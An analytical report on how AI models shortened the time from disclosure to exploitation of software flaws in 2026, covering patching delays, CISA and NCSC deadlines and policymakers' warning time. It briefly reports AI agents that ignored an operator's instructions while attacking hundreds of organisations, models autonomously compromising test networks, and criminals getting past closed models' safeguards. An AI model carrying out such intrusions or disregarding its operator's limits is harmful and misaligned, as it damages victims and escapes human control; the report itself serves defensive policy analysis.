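The time to exploit for the PHP flaws of October 2026 depends on how it is measured. It is minus four days if measured from disclosure to the first attempt that Amazon saw. It is positive if only successful attacks count, because experts had confirmed none by two days after the patch. One of the flaws appeared in a 2024 audit, so measuring from its discovery gives about two years.

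Every version of the figure also depends on someone noticing the first attack. For *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for early traces of flaws that later became public. They found 18 that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had identified as zero-days. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. Published intervals are therefore probably too long, and part of their decline may come from better detection.

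### From 63 days to minus seven

The best-known series comes from Google and its incident-response firm, Mandiant. It starts at an average of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's earlier reports put the average at 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, 32 days for 2021–22, and 5 days for 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025.

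The average fell by 70 days, and 58 of those days were lost by 2023, when models were still little help with exploits, so AI can hardly explain most of the decline. It is more likely that more groups were buying or finding zero-days and that defenders were catching more of them, which adds negative numbers to the average. Mandiant doesn't attribute the last part of the fall to AI either. Kutscher writes that the company does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

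The average is also sensitive to outliers. For 2023, Mandiant excluded 15 flaws as outliers and said that including them would have raised the average from 5 days to 47.

VulnCheck's data show much less of a collapse. Of the flaws first known to have been exploited in 2024, attackers had used 23.6% on or before the day of their CVE entry. That share rose to about 29% in 2025 and fell back to 23.4% in the first half of 2026 (Garrity 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Over the same half-year, the median time from CVE entry to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

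That last figure sounds like a sharp acceleration, but the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) makes it less dramatic:

| First known attack, counted from the CVE entry | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

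The share of exploited flaws that attackers used within a month barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in the first half of 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the newly exploited flaws were more than a year old. This may be partly because attackers had many more new flaws to choose from. The number of CVE entries grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number of exploited flaws grew by 10%.

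Other samples give very different answers. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), a consultant's blog post, quotes figures from the security company Checkmarx that put the median time before a flaw is used at 840 days in 2018 and under two days in 2026. Google's figure for 2018 is 63 days, so the two companies must be counting different flaws or different events. Checkmarx's higher starting figure is therefore not evidence that defenders have lost more time than Google's data suggests.

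The security company Rapid7 counts more fast attacks than VulnCheck. It found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). An earlier Rapid7 report (2026) found that attackers had used 146 newly disclosed severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Exploitation looks faster in a sample of new flaws than in one that includes old ones, because a report published in October cannot include a one-year delay for a flaw disclosed that July. VulnCheck also counts many flaws in add-ons for website software, which attackers may treat as less urgent than flaws in a company's firewall.

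The data up to June 2026 therefore show no clear jump that AI would explain. But in September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Rapid7's third-quarter figure fits that conclusion, but one quarter of data from one company isn't enough to confirm it.

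### Why a patch also helps attackers

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can learn where the fault was. Turning that knowledge into a reliable attack used to take a specialist days or weeks. Attackers made that effort for only the few flaws they found most useful, so slow defenders could ignore the rest without being harmed.

Models reduce the specialist labour needed to exploit a flaw. In an early study, published in April 2024 as *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The model exploited 87% of them when given their public descriptions and 7% without them. The set was tiny and GPT-4 is now very old, but the gap explains why disclosure is so dangerous, because a public description removes most of the work of finding a flaw and a model can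 do much of what remains. By July 2026, the best closed models could build a complete exploit for about half of the browser flaws in ExploitBench.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the clearest case outside a laboratory. On 31 August 2026, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management product that schools and offices use. Its maker had disclosed two flaws four days earlier. The agents wrote exploits for both and broke into the first victim in under four hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

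The model was cheap and open-weight, so this is some of the best evidence so far that a smaller actor can do serious damage without a frontier model. The operator had poor control over the agents, which ignored instructions to leave 28 countries alone. But defenders who needed a week to install the patch were too late.

Attackers may need less than a patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a programmer who had heard roughly what an unpublished flaw was about and found that his own agents could locate it from that alone, well before the public patch. If this works often, the time to exploit should be counted from when people begin to talk about a flaw, and news of a coming patch is itself dangerous.

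Cheaper exploits could also lead attackers to use more flaws. In the first half of 2026, newly exploited flaws amounted to only 1.4% of new CVE entries. Some of the others are useless to an attacker, but some were probably never worth an expert's time. A model that can try hundreds of these flaws for a few dollars each makes obscure software a more attractive target, and small businesses use a lot of it.

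So far this hasn't shown up in the counts. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. A larger problem is that researchers found and reported these flaws. Criminals don't request CVE numbers for flaws they find with AI, so we can learn little from this sample about the flaws that attackers find themselves.

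### How long organisations take to patch

Patching takes much longer than the installation itself. A large company may not know which of its machines run the affected product. It usually tests the patch before installing it, because a bad patch can stop the business, and then has to find a time to restart the system.

Figures from the telecoms company Verizon suggest that organisations are getting worse at fixing known flaws. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, and Heaton gives the previous year's figure as 32. Since only about a quarter of the flaws were fully fixed, the median presumably covers only those, so 43 days understates how long a typical flaw stays open. In October, Poireault (2026)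 reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the credit-rating company Moody's had found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws.

Neither median is broken down by firm size, and solid figures for small firms are hard to find, partly because many don't use the scanning services that would produce the data. Some small firms patch quickly because their computers update automatically overnight. Others depend on a contractor to install patches. Even if the contractor comes once a month and installs everything each time, a patch released on a random day waits about 15 days on average.

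Industrial systems take longer to patch, for better reasons. The computer that controls a chemical plant may run around the clock, and restarting it can mean stopping production and repeating safety checks. If a plant has one planned shutdown a year, even diligent engineers will wait six months on average to install a new patch. Such plants rely less on patching and more on keeping their control systems off the internet, but they lose that protection if somebody connects one for convenience.

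Putting the two intervals together gives a rough measure of danger:

*exposure = days to patch − days to first attack*

A positive result is the number of days the organisation stayed vulnerable after attackers began using the flaw, and a negative result means the organisation patched first.

| Days to patch | Days to first attack | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (Verizon, 2025) | 80 (VulnCheck, first half of 2026) | −37 days |
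| 87 (Moody's, October 2026) | 80 (VulnCheck, first half of 2026) | 7 days |
| 87 (Moody's, October 2026) | 7 or fewer (Rapid7, third quarter of 2026) | 80 days or more |
| 87 (Moody's, October 2026) | −7 (Google, 2025) | 94 days |

(Rapid7 gives a share, not a median, but if 71% of exploitation starts within a week, the median can't be more than seven days. Google's figure is a mean.)

Published figures give answers ranging from five weeks of safety to three months of danger, which is a good reason to distrust any single headline number. Subtracting one median from another also doesn't give the exposure of a typical organisation, and the first attack anywhere in the world seldom hits any given organisation. For a small firm, the main danger may begin when criminals automate the exploit and try it on everybody.

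VulnCheck's breakdown gives a better idea of the benefit of faster patching, if we assume that a patch is available on the day of each CVE entry. An organisation that took a year to install each patch would still have beaten the first known attack for 30% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026. Patching within a month raises that to 61%, and patching within a day raises it to about 77%. Most organisations could manage to patch within a month, but patching within a day is far harder and adds only about half as many percentage points. For the remaining 23%, attackers had already started, so faster patching would not have helped.

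### Shorter deadlines

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws, and many private companies voluntarily follow its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Its 2021 directive usually gave agencies 14 days to fix recent flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones. CISA replaced those deadlines on 10 June 2026, citing as one reason that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" (CISA, 2026).

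The new directive asks four questions about each flaw. Can people reach the machine from the internet? Are attackers known to have used the flaw? Can they automate the whole attack? Does it give them total control or only partial control? The answers produce 16 combinations, of which Tenable describes these:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Known attacks, machine on the internet, automatable, total control | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
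| No known attacks, but machine on the internet, automatable, total control | 3 days |
| Known attacks, internal machine, not automatable, partial control | 14 days |
| Internal machine, automatable, partial control | 60 days |
| None of the four dangers applies | Next major upgrade |

Published summaries disagree about some cases in between. According to Tenable, the three-day deadline applies to every listed flaw that gives an attacker total control, even on an internal machine. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it applies to such a flaw on an internal machine only if the attack can also be automated.

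The deferrals are as important as the three-day rule, because a security team that can put off most fixes has some chance of making the urgent ones in time. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's systems, 1% of the vulnerabilities it counted needed fixing in three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies had until about 7 December 2026 to meet the full deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for the companies it covers.

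According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the accompanying guidance sets deadlines in hours for the worst flaws. An agency should decide within two hours of a listing whether the flaw needs the fastest response, preserve evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and report within 72 hours on whether anyone got in. A government department with a night shift can meet these deadlines, but a small business such as a dentist's practice can't.

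A fast deadline helps only if the flaw is on the list that triggers it. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch, to deal with the PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). But in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

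Researchers who find flaws also set deadlines for the software's maker to fix them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, made 90 days the best-known standard. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, if the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so customers can install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes reports between researchers and companies, has long used 45 days. The private mailing list on which Linux distributors prepare fixes allows at most 14.

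These periods are based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. To use invented figures, if the chance that someone else finds it is 0.1% a day, the risk over 90 days is about 9%. If capable models raise the daily chance to 1%, the risk is about 60% over 90 days and still 26% over 30. That is a reason for shorter periods, as is Madhavapeddy's experience with the rumour. In July 2025, Project Zero began naming the affected product within a week of reporting each flaw, without technical details, to prompt companies downstream to prepare. A year later, such an announcement may help someone with a few hundred agents find the flaw.

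Many open-source projects have only one or two unpaid maintainers, who may not be able to fix a flaw before its disclosure deadline. Publishing the flaw anyway gives attackers a zero-day. Anthropic seems to have faced this problem with the flaws from Project Glasswing. Garrity counts more than 150 findings that were still unpublished after their disclosure deadline, and he criticises the company for this. But waiting may have been safer if the fixes weren't ready.

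### The NCSC's advice of 1 December

In May 2026, Britain's NCSC warned that AI would expose decades of neglected flaws at once and cause a wave of patches. It told organisations to automate updates where they could, according to The Record. After two OpenAI models compromised AISI's Zero Energy network, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) asked organisations to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

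Its first piece of advice, however, is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. Many of the rest can go behind a corporate login. If an organisation can't scan, patch or monitor an old system that faces the internet, it should replace or remove it, and until then assume somebody may already have broken in. Limiting access is the sensible answer to zero-days, because attackers use these flaws before any patch exists but can't use them on a machine they can't reach.

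The NCSC thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It adds that such attacks would probably be detectable. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time, and the time available is also shrinking. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to the gang that would exploit it. By 2025 the median was 22 seconds, according to Kutscher, because they had started installing the gang's tools during the break-in. This change is due more to division of labour than to AI, but it means that leaving even a minor alert over a weekend may be unsafe.

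Patching within hours is an ambitious target when the median is weeks. It is also risky, because it leaves little time to test the patches. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The risk is usually worth taking for a system on the internet with a flaw that criminals are already using, but it may not be for an internal machine in an operating theatre.

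### Whom does equal access favour?

Defenders would have some advantages even if attackers got the same models on the same day. A software company can search its own code before release, with the design documents and the programmers at hand, while an outsider often has only the finished product. Once the company fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against any copy that has received the fix.

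Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to fix all the dangerous ones, and each fix helps only where somebody has installed it. Attackers can also tolerate mistakes better. If an attacker's agent fails to exploit one victim, it moves on to the next, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system causes the same kind of harm as an attack.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The paper calls this offensive-then-defensive scaling and gives the search for software flaws as one example.

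A simple calculation shows how it works. Let a program have 1,000 flaws, and let the attackers and the program's maker each find any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of each other. The number that the attackers know and the maker doesn't is

*1,000 × p × (1 − p)*

If a program has 1,000 flaws, and its maker and attackers search independently and each find 10% of them, 90 flaws are known only to the attackers. That number rises to 250 when each side finds half, then falls back to 90 when each finds 90%, because the maker has already found almost everything the attackers find. Better tools for both sides therefore hurt defenders at first and help them later.

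This assumes that every customer installs every patch. If a share *u* of them haven't done so when the attackers arrive, the average customer is open to

*1,000 × p × (1 − p + p × u)*

flaws that the attackers know:

| Each side finds | Everyone patches | 20% haven't patched | 50% haven't patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of flaws | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 50% of flaws | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 90% of flaws | 90 | 252 | 495 |

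The turn in the defenders' favour is much weaker if 20% of customers are unpatched, and it disappears once half are, so that better searching only helps the attackers. On this simple model, the long-run balance depends more on how quickly ordinary customers install patches than on who has the better AI. Verizon's 26% figure is therefore discouraging.

The formula leaves out one effect that helps defenders and one that hurts them. If both sides use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a maker who searches first can remove more of what attackers would find than the formula predicts. But programmers keep writing new code, and they write more of it with AI, which adds new flaws to the stock of 1,000.

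The evidence from 2026 is better for defenders than one might expect. By November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, as Martin reports, but attacks had not risen to match. Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the danger has been "real but modest". But his data end in June, two months before the attack on the print-management software and about five months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

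Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, took the opposite view in September, arguing that AI would help attackers more because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. A model can write a patch in minutes, but people still have to persuade a finance director to replace a working server and get several departments to agree on a restart time.

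These two views are compatible if they describe different defenders. Google or Microsoft has the money to search all its own code for flaws, and it can push the fixes to its customers. A school with an old print server gets the patch free, but somebody there has to know that the server exists. Most successful attacks in the NCSC's latest annual review still used known flaws, stolen logins or deception (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). A software company finding more bugs doesn't make any of those methods harder.

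Small organisations can avoid part of the problem by running less software themselves. When a firm uses email or accounting software as an online service, the provider installs each patch once for all its customers, so almost none of them are left with an unpatched version. This makes them dependent on the provider, and one successful attack there can reach them all. Online services are still the better choice for most firms without a security team. They don't help with equipment that has to stay in the building, such as routers, cameras and print servers, which often has no automatic updates and sometimes comes from a manufacturer that no longer exists.

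## How much warning do policymakers get, and how fast have they acted?

A company can install a patch in a day if it has to, but governments work through guidance, orders, contracts and laws, which take days to years. The time they have to act runs from when they learn of a new ability to when it appears in a model that anyone can download. In 2026 they had about seven months between Mythos Preview and a downloadable model of roughly the same ability, and they published mostly warnings in that time. The United States ordered its civilian agencies to patch by risk, with three days for the worst flaws. Britain committed £130 million to new defences, but the NCSC set out that spending on 3 November, one day before the date Moonshot had promised for the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

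### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. They wanted governments to track advanced chips, and developers to guard model weights and build in safeguards.

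Toner agrees that a capable enough model could help a small group do enormous damage, but doubts that anyone can keep such a model out of reach for long. A government can track who might build the next record-breaking model by watching the handful of companies with huge computing clusters. Stopping everyone from having a model good enough to break into a power grid is much harder, because the cost of reaching that level of ability falls every year. Toner thinks that what once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. To enforce a ban, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller buyers, and they would still miss more of them each year.

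She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land is a suspect. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, real nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. States could enforce it to some extent only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas a file of model weights can be copied for almost nothing.

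Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limits on building and spreading AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they block useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommended putting more effort into adaptation, which means reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or repair the damage afterwards. To limit the harm from hacking, for example, a water company might take its pump controls off the internet, watch its network for intruders, and keep backups that an intruder can't reach.

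Toner's essay adds that the time to prepare is limited. While only a few closed models have an ability, outsiders can see what criminals will soon have and prepare for it. She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not a cybersecurity expert and offers these suggestions only as a sketch.

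Some people reply that defenders need no special effort because they will always have a better model than the attackers. Toner thinks relying on a better model will work in some cases, but somebody still has to use it for defense.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short. Operators may find it extremely hard to change how they run their systems, and several new threats could arrive at once. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no new model to test and almost no buffer. If AI advances very quickly on many fronts, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

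### Who knows, and since when?

The buffer starts when somebody outside the developer learns of the ability. If a company trains a model in January and tells nobody until April, and an open-weight model matches it in October, the ability has existed for nine months but defenders have had six to prepare. Hospitals and software companies had nothing to act on while Mythos Preview was in-house at Anthropic before April 2026.

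Some outsiders also find out earlier than others. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days before it published the results, so British officials had up to 18 days' more notice of the model's abilities than a hospital's security team.

A good forecast can start the buffer before the model is finished. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working zero-day exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The announcement said Astra had no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so it must have come after the break-in. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling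 out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, so the public had at most about two months' notice.

The phrase "cannot rule out" was vague but useful to anyone who took it seriously. Eighty-nine days after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI published its evidence that the model could take over a hardened test network.

### How much of the time is usable?

A simple sum shows what is left for any particular response:

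*usable time = capability lag + notice before release − time to notice − time to decide − time to carry out*

A positive result means that the response is in place before an open-weight model has the ability. The table below is an illustration based on a lag of 180 days and no notice before release. The delays come from real cases, only some of which were responses to AI.

| Response | Real case | Days to notice and decide | Days to carry out | Days left |
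|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance note | NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy tests, 2026 | 18 | 87 | 75 |
| Emergency order | CISA's order on the Log4Shell flaw, 2021 | 7 | 6 | 167 |
| Standing order | CISA's patching directive, 2026 | 64 | 180 | −64 |
| Procurement | NHS move to Windows 10 after WannaCry | 351 | 626 | −797 |
| Statute | California's AI safety law, SB 53 | 265 | 94 | −179 |

The NCSC published its advice 18 days after AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. Advice helps only once someone follows it, so the 87-day figure measures patching. It is Moody's median time to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. CISA issued its 2026 directive 64 days after Mythos Preview and gave agencies about 180 more days to comply fully. CISA had probably started work on the directive before Mythos Preview, in which case such an order takes longer than 64 days to produce.

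Almost a year after WannaCry, the British government announced a deal to move the NHS to Windows 10, aiming to finish by January 2020. California's SB 53 took under nine months from its introduction to the governor's signature, not counting the time legislators took to notice the problem, and came into force three months later. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, will take about 22 months from its introduction to come into force.

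The signs in the last column are fairly robust to changes in the assumptions. A month's notice adds 30 days to every row, but the late ones are still late. If the lag is only four months, the guidance note still has 15 days to spare. If the lag is seven months, the standing order is still more than a month late.

An emergency order fixes only one flaw, even though it may seem the best option. CISA could order agencies to deal with Log4Shell in 2021 because everyone knew which program was at fault. No similar order exists for AI models' new ability to build exploits, because that affects all software at once. CISA could act within a week because Congress had given it the power years before. A government that expects more jumps in hacking ability like Mythos Preview's could pass a law granting emergency powers now and decide later when to use them.

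Slow measures may still be worth taking. A procurement that comes too late for the abilities of April 2026 might be in time for those of 2028, and moving off an unsupported operating system helps against every kind of attacker. Disaster also doesn't follow immediately when the buffer ends. Anyone could download GLM-5.3 for over a month in early autumn, and there was no visible wave of attacks. But the buffer can also be shorter than calculated, because criminals who get past a closed model's safeguards don't have to wait for an open one.

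### The sequence in 2026

In the spring, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British ministers published an open letter about the threat, and in May the NCSC warned of a coming wave of patches. NCSC New Zealand published separate guidance for technical staff and business leaders. These are the later steps with exact dates:

| Date | Step | Days since Mythos Preview | Days since the row above | Kind |
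|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected companies | 0 | | |
| 10 June | CISA changes its patching deadlines | 64 | 64 | Measure |
| 12 June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | 66 | 2 | Measure, lifted after 18 days |
| 22 June | Five Eyes statement | 76 | 10 | Warning |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 | 107 | 31 | Warning |
| 24 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service | 200 | 93 | |
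| 3 November | NCSC annual review | 210 | 10 | Warning, with new spending |
| 4 November | Moonshot's promised date for the weights | 211 | 1 | |
| 1 December | NCSC advice after the Zero Energy result | 238 | 27 | Warning |
| 8 December | AISI finds Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5 | 245 | 7 | Warning |

In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) said that assumptions about risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The five countries rarely issue joint public statements of this kind. The agencies thought AI was more likely to make existing kinds of attack faster and more effective than to create new kinds.

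*Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that the agencies advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. An adviser could have given most of this advice before the WannaCry attack in 2017. The agencies named no particular model and issued no orders, so the statement's effect depended on company directors reading it and paying for the changes.

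The firm added that the most advanced AI-enabled operations would probably remain with highly capable states, while other groups used commercial or open-source tools to improve what they already did. Seven weeks later, one person with a cheap open-weight model attacked hundreds of organisations through their print-management software, though that attack may not count as "most advanced".

AISI's lag study came out in the second half of July, about halfway through the seven months. It called the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" and gave AISI's first estimate of that gap for hacking. Policymakers already had a rough figure from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data to put the gap in general performance at four to eight months. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports that AISI warned open models could soon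 have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. The warning was right, but its vague timing made it hard to use for planning budgets.

Moonshot's two releases show how little time an evaluator may get. The company planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching it as a service, and UK AISI and CAISI published their test results four days before that deadline. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched its next model on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, again 11 days later. AISI published its comparison 34 days after the promised date. Criminals could therefore use the model for about a month before network operators learned officially that a downloadable model had reached the level of Mythos 5.

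Martin reports that the British government had begun using frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own networks. One project, DROMOS, started as a four-week pilot. The government then extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The project is one of the clearest public examples of a government working to fix its security problems while only closed models have these hacking abilities.

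The NCSC also plans a £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to search for flaws across British infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million funds the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents, previewed by the government in July, that will detect and block attacks inside organisations. The combined £130 million is less than the direct costs of about £196 million that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported from a single attack in 2025, a figure Constantin takes from the NCSC's review.

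Neither programme could have helped many organisations by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The British government's plan to consult on making technology companies liable for insecure products will take even longer to have an effect, since any law would come after the consultation. CISA's directive changed the most behaviour soonest, but it binds only civilian federal agencies, and their final deadline fell on about 7 December, a month after Moonshot's promised date. Small firms mostly got advice, and nobody has published figures on how many followed it.

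The governments' slow response has done them little harm so far, because attacks have not risen to match the newly found flaws. A minister who had spent billions in May because of Mythos Preview would have struggled to justify the spending in November.

### What the NCSC expected, and when

British intelligence analysts attach fixed ranges to their words. A "realistic possibility" means a probability of about 40–50%, "likely" means 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. This makes it possible to compare the NCSC's judgements across three years:

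| Published | Judgement | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certainly |
| May 2025 | AI will make threats more frequent and intense | Almost certainly |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
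| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking by 2028 | Highly likely |
| December 2026 | Open-weight models will reach the hacking ability of today's best closed ones during 2027 | Likely |

The NCSC's main judgement in 2024 was that AI would increase cyber attacks, which would be hard to prove wrong because the volume of attacks tends to rise anyway. In 2025 it added that there would almost certainly be a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. By November 2026 it was predicting a particular kind of attack on a particular kind of target by a set year. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published the same month, also looks ahead to 2028.

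A prediction about "AI-powered malware" may still be hard to check. If ransomware shuts down a British power company in 2027, investigators may never find out whether an AI model wrote it.

The NCSC was right that AI tools would reach a wider range of attackers, but models automated whole attacks on test networks sooner than it had expected. Nobody has shown a model doing this against a defended company. The NCSC now tells organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

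The number of nationally significant cyber incidents in Britain fell by about 60% in the year to August 2026, although the 2025 assessment pointed to a rise. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin. Its review of the previous year had counted 204 nationally significant incidents. The centre may have changed how it grades incidents, and one country's count varies a lot from year to year. The period also ended before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released.

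The forecast about open-weight models matters most for planning. The NCSC's blog post of 1 December, as reported by KBY Technologies, says an open-weight model is likely to match today's closed frontier by the end of 2027, based on AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If "likely" has its official meaning there, the NCSC sees a 25–45% chance that this won't happen. That looks too cautious, because even with a twelve-month lag, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in 2027.

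The forecast could be wrong if the most advanced models have improved by more than usual, or if Chinese developers stop publishing their best models. Its probability wording may also be less precise than it looks, since the same post elsewhere uses "possible – perhaps likely", which isn't on the official scale. Even so, a security team would do better to plan for the spring of 2027 than to count on the forecast being wrong.

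### Testing before release

When a developer lets AISI or CAISI test a model before release, the government learns what the model can do without relying on the company's word. A test 30 days before release adds at most 30 days of notice to the sum above. Defenders outside government gain those days only if someone tells them the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch but published afterwards, so most companies got no extra time.

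Publishing earlier might make a developer less willing to hand over an unfinished model, since competitors could see the results. Early results can also be wrong. A short notice giving the type of ability and the expected release date would avoid most of these problems, and OpenAI's announcement about Astra was roughly this kind of notice.

Testing can't reveal anything about a model that nobody submits, including one that a company keeps for its own use. It also misses what people later learn to do with a model. AISI describes its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or more computing power might get more out of the same model. No security team was defending the test network, so the tests could not show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

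Evaluators can run out of hard enough tests. A model solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI used it, and evaluators can't use a range that every new model completes to tell which model is better. If a replacement takes another five months to build, AISI could lack a hard enough test for most of a capability lag.

Evaluators also can't tell much from tests of closed models about when an open-weight model will catch up, so they have to test open-weight models too. Moonshot could lengthen the warning considerably by giving evaluators the model a month earlier or by waiting longer to publish the weights.

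### Incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Starting 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The 12-day difference could matter a lot during an ongoing attack, but it matters much less for preparing a country's hospitals, where patching alone takes months.

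Both clocks start late because the developer first has to find out what happened. Anthropic's service was used to extort 17 organisations over about three months before the company stopped it. In the case of the young man in Addis Ababa, the clocks might never have started, because OALABS found his files, rather than the developer.

California's definition is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that result when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm more likely. A criminal who uses Claude to rob 14 companies probably falls outside the definition. Even if an incident qualifies, the public might not hear about it, because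 California exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised yearly summaries.

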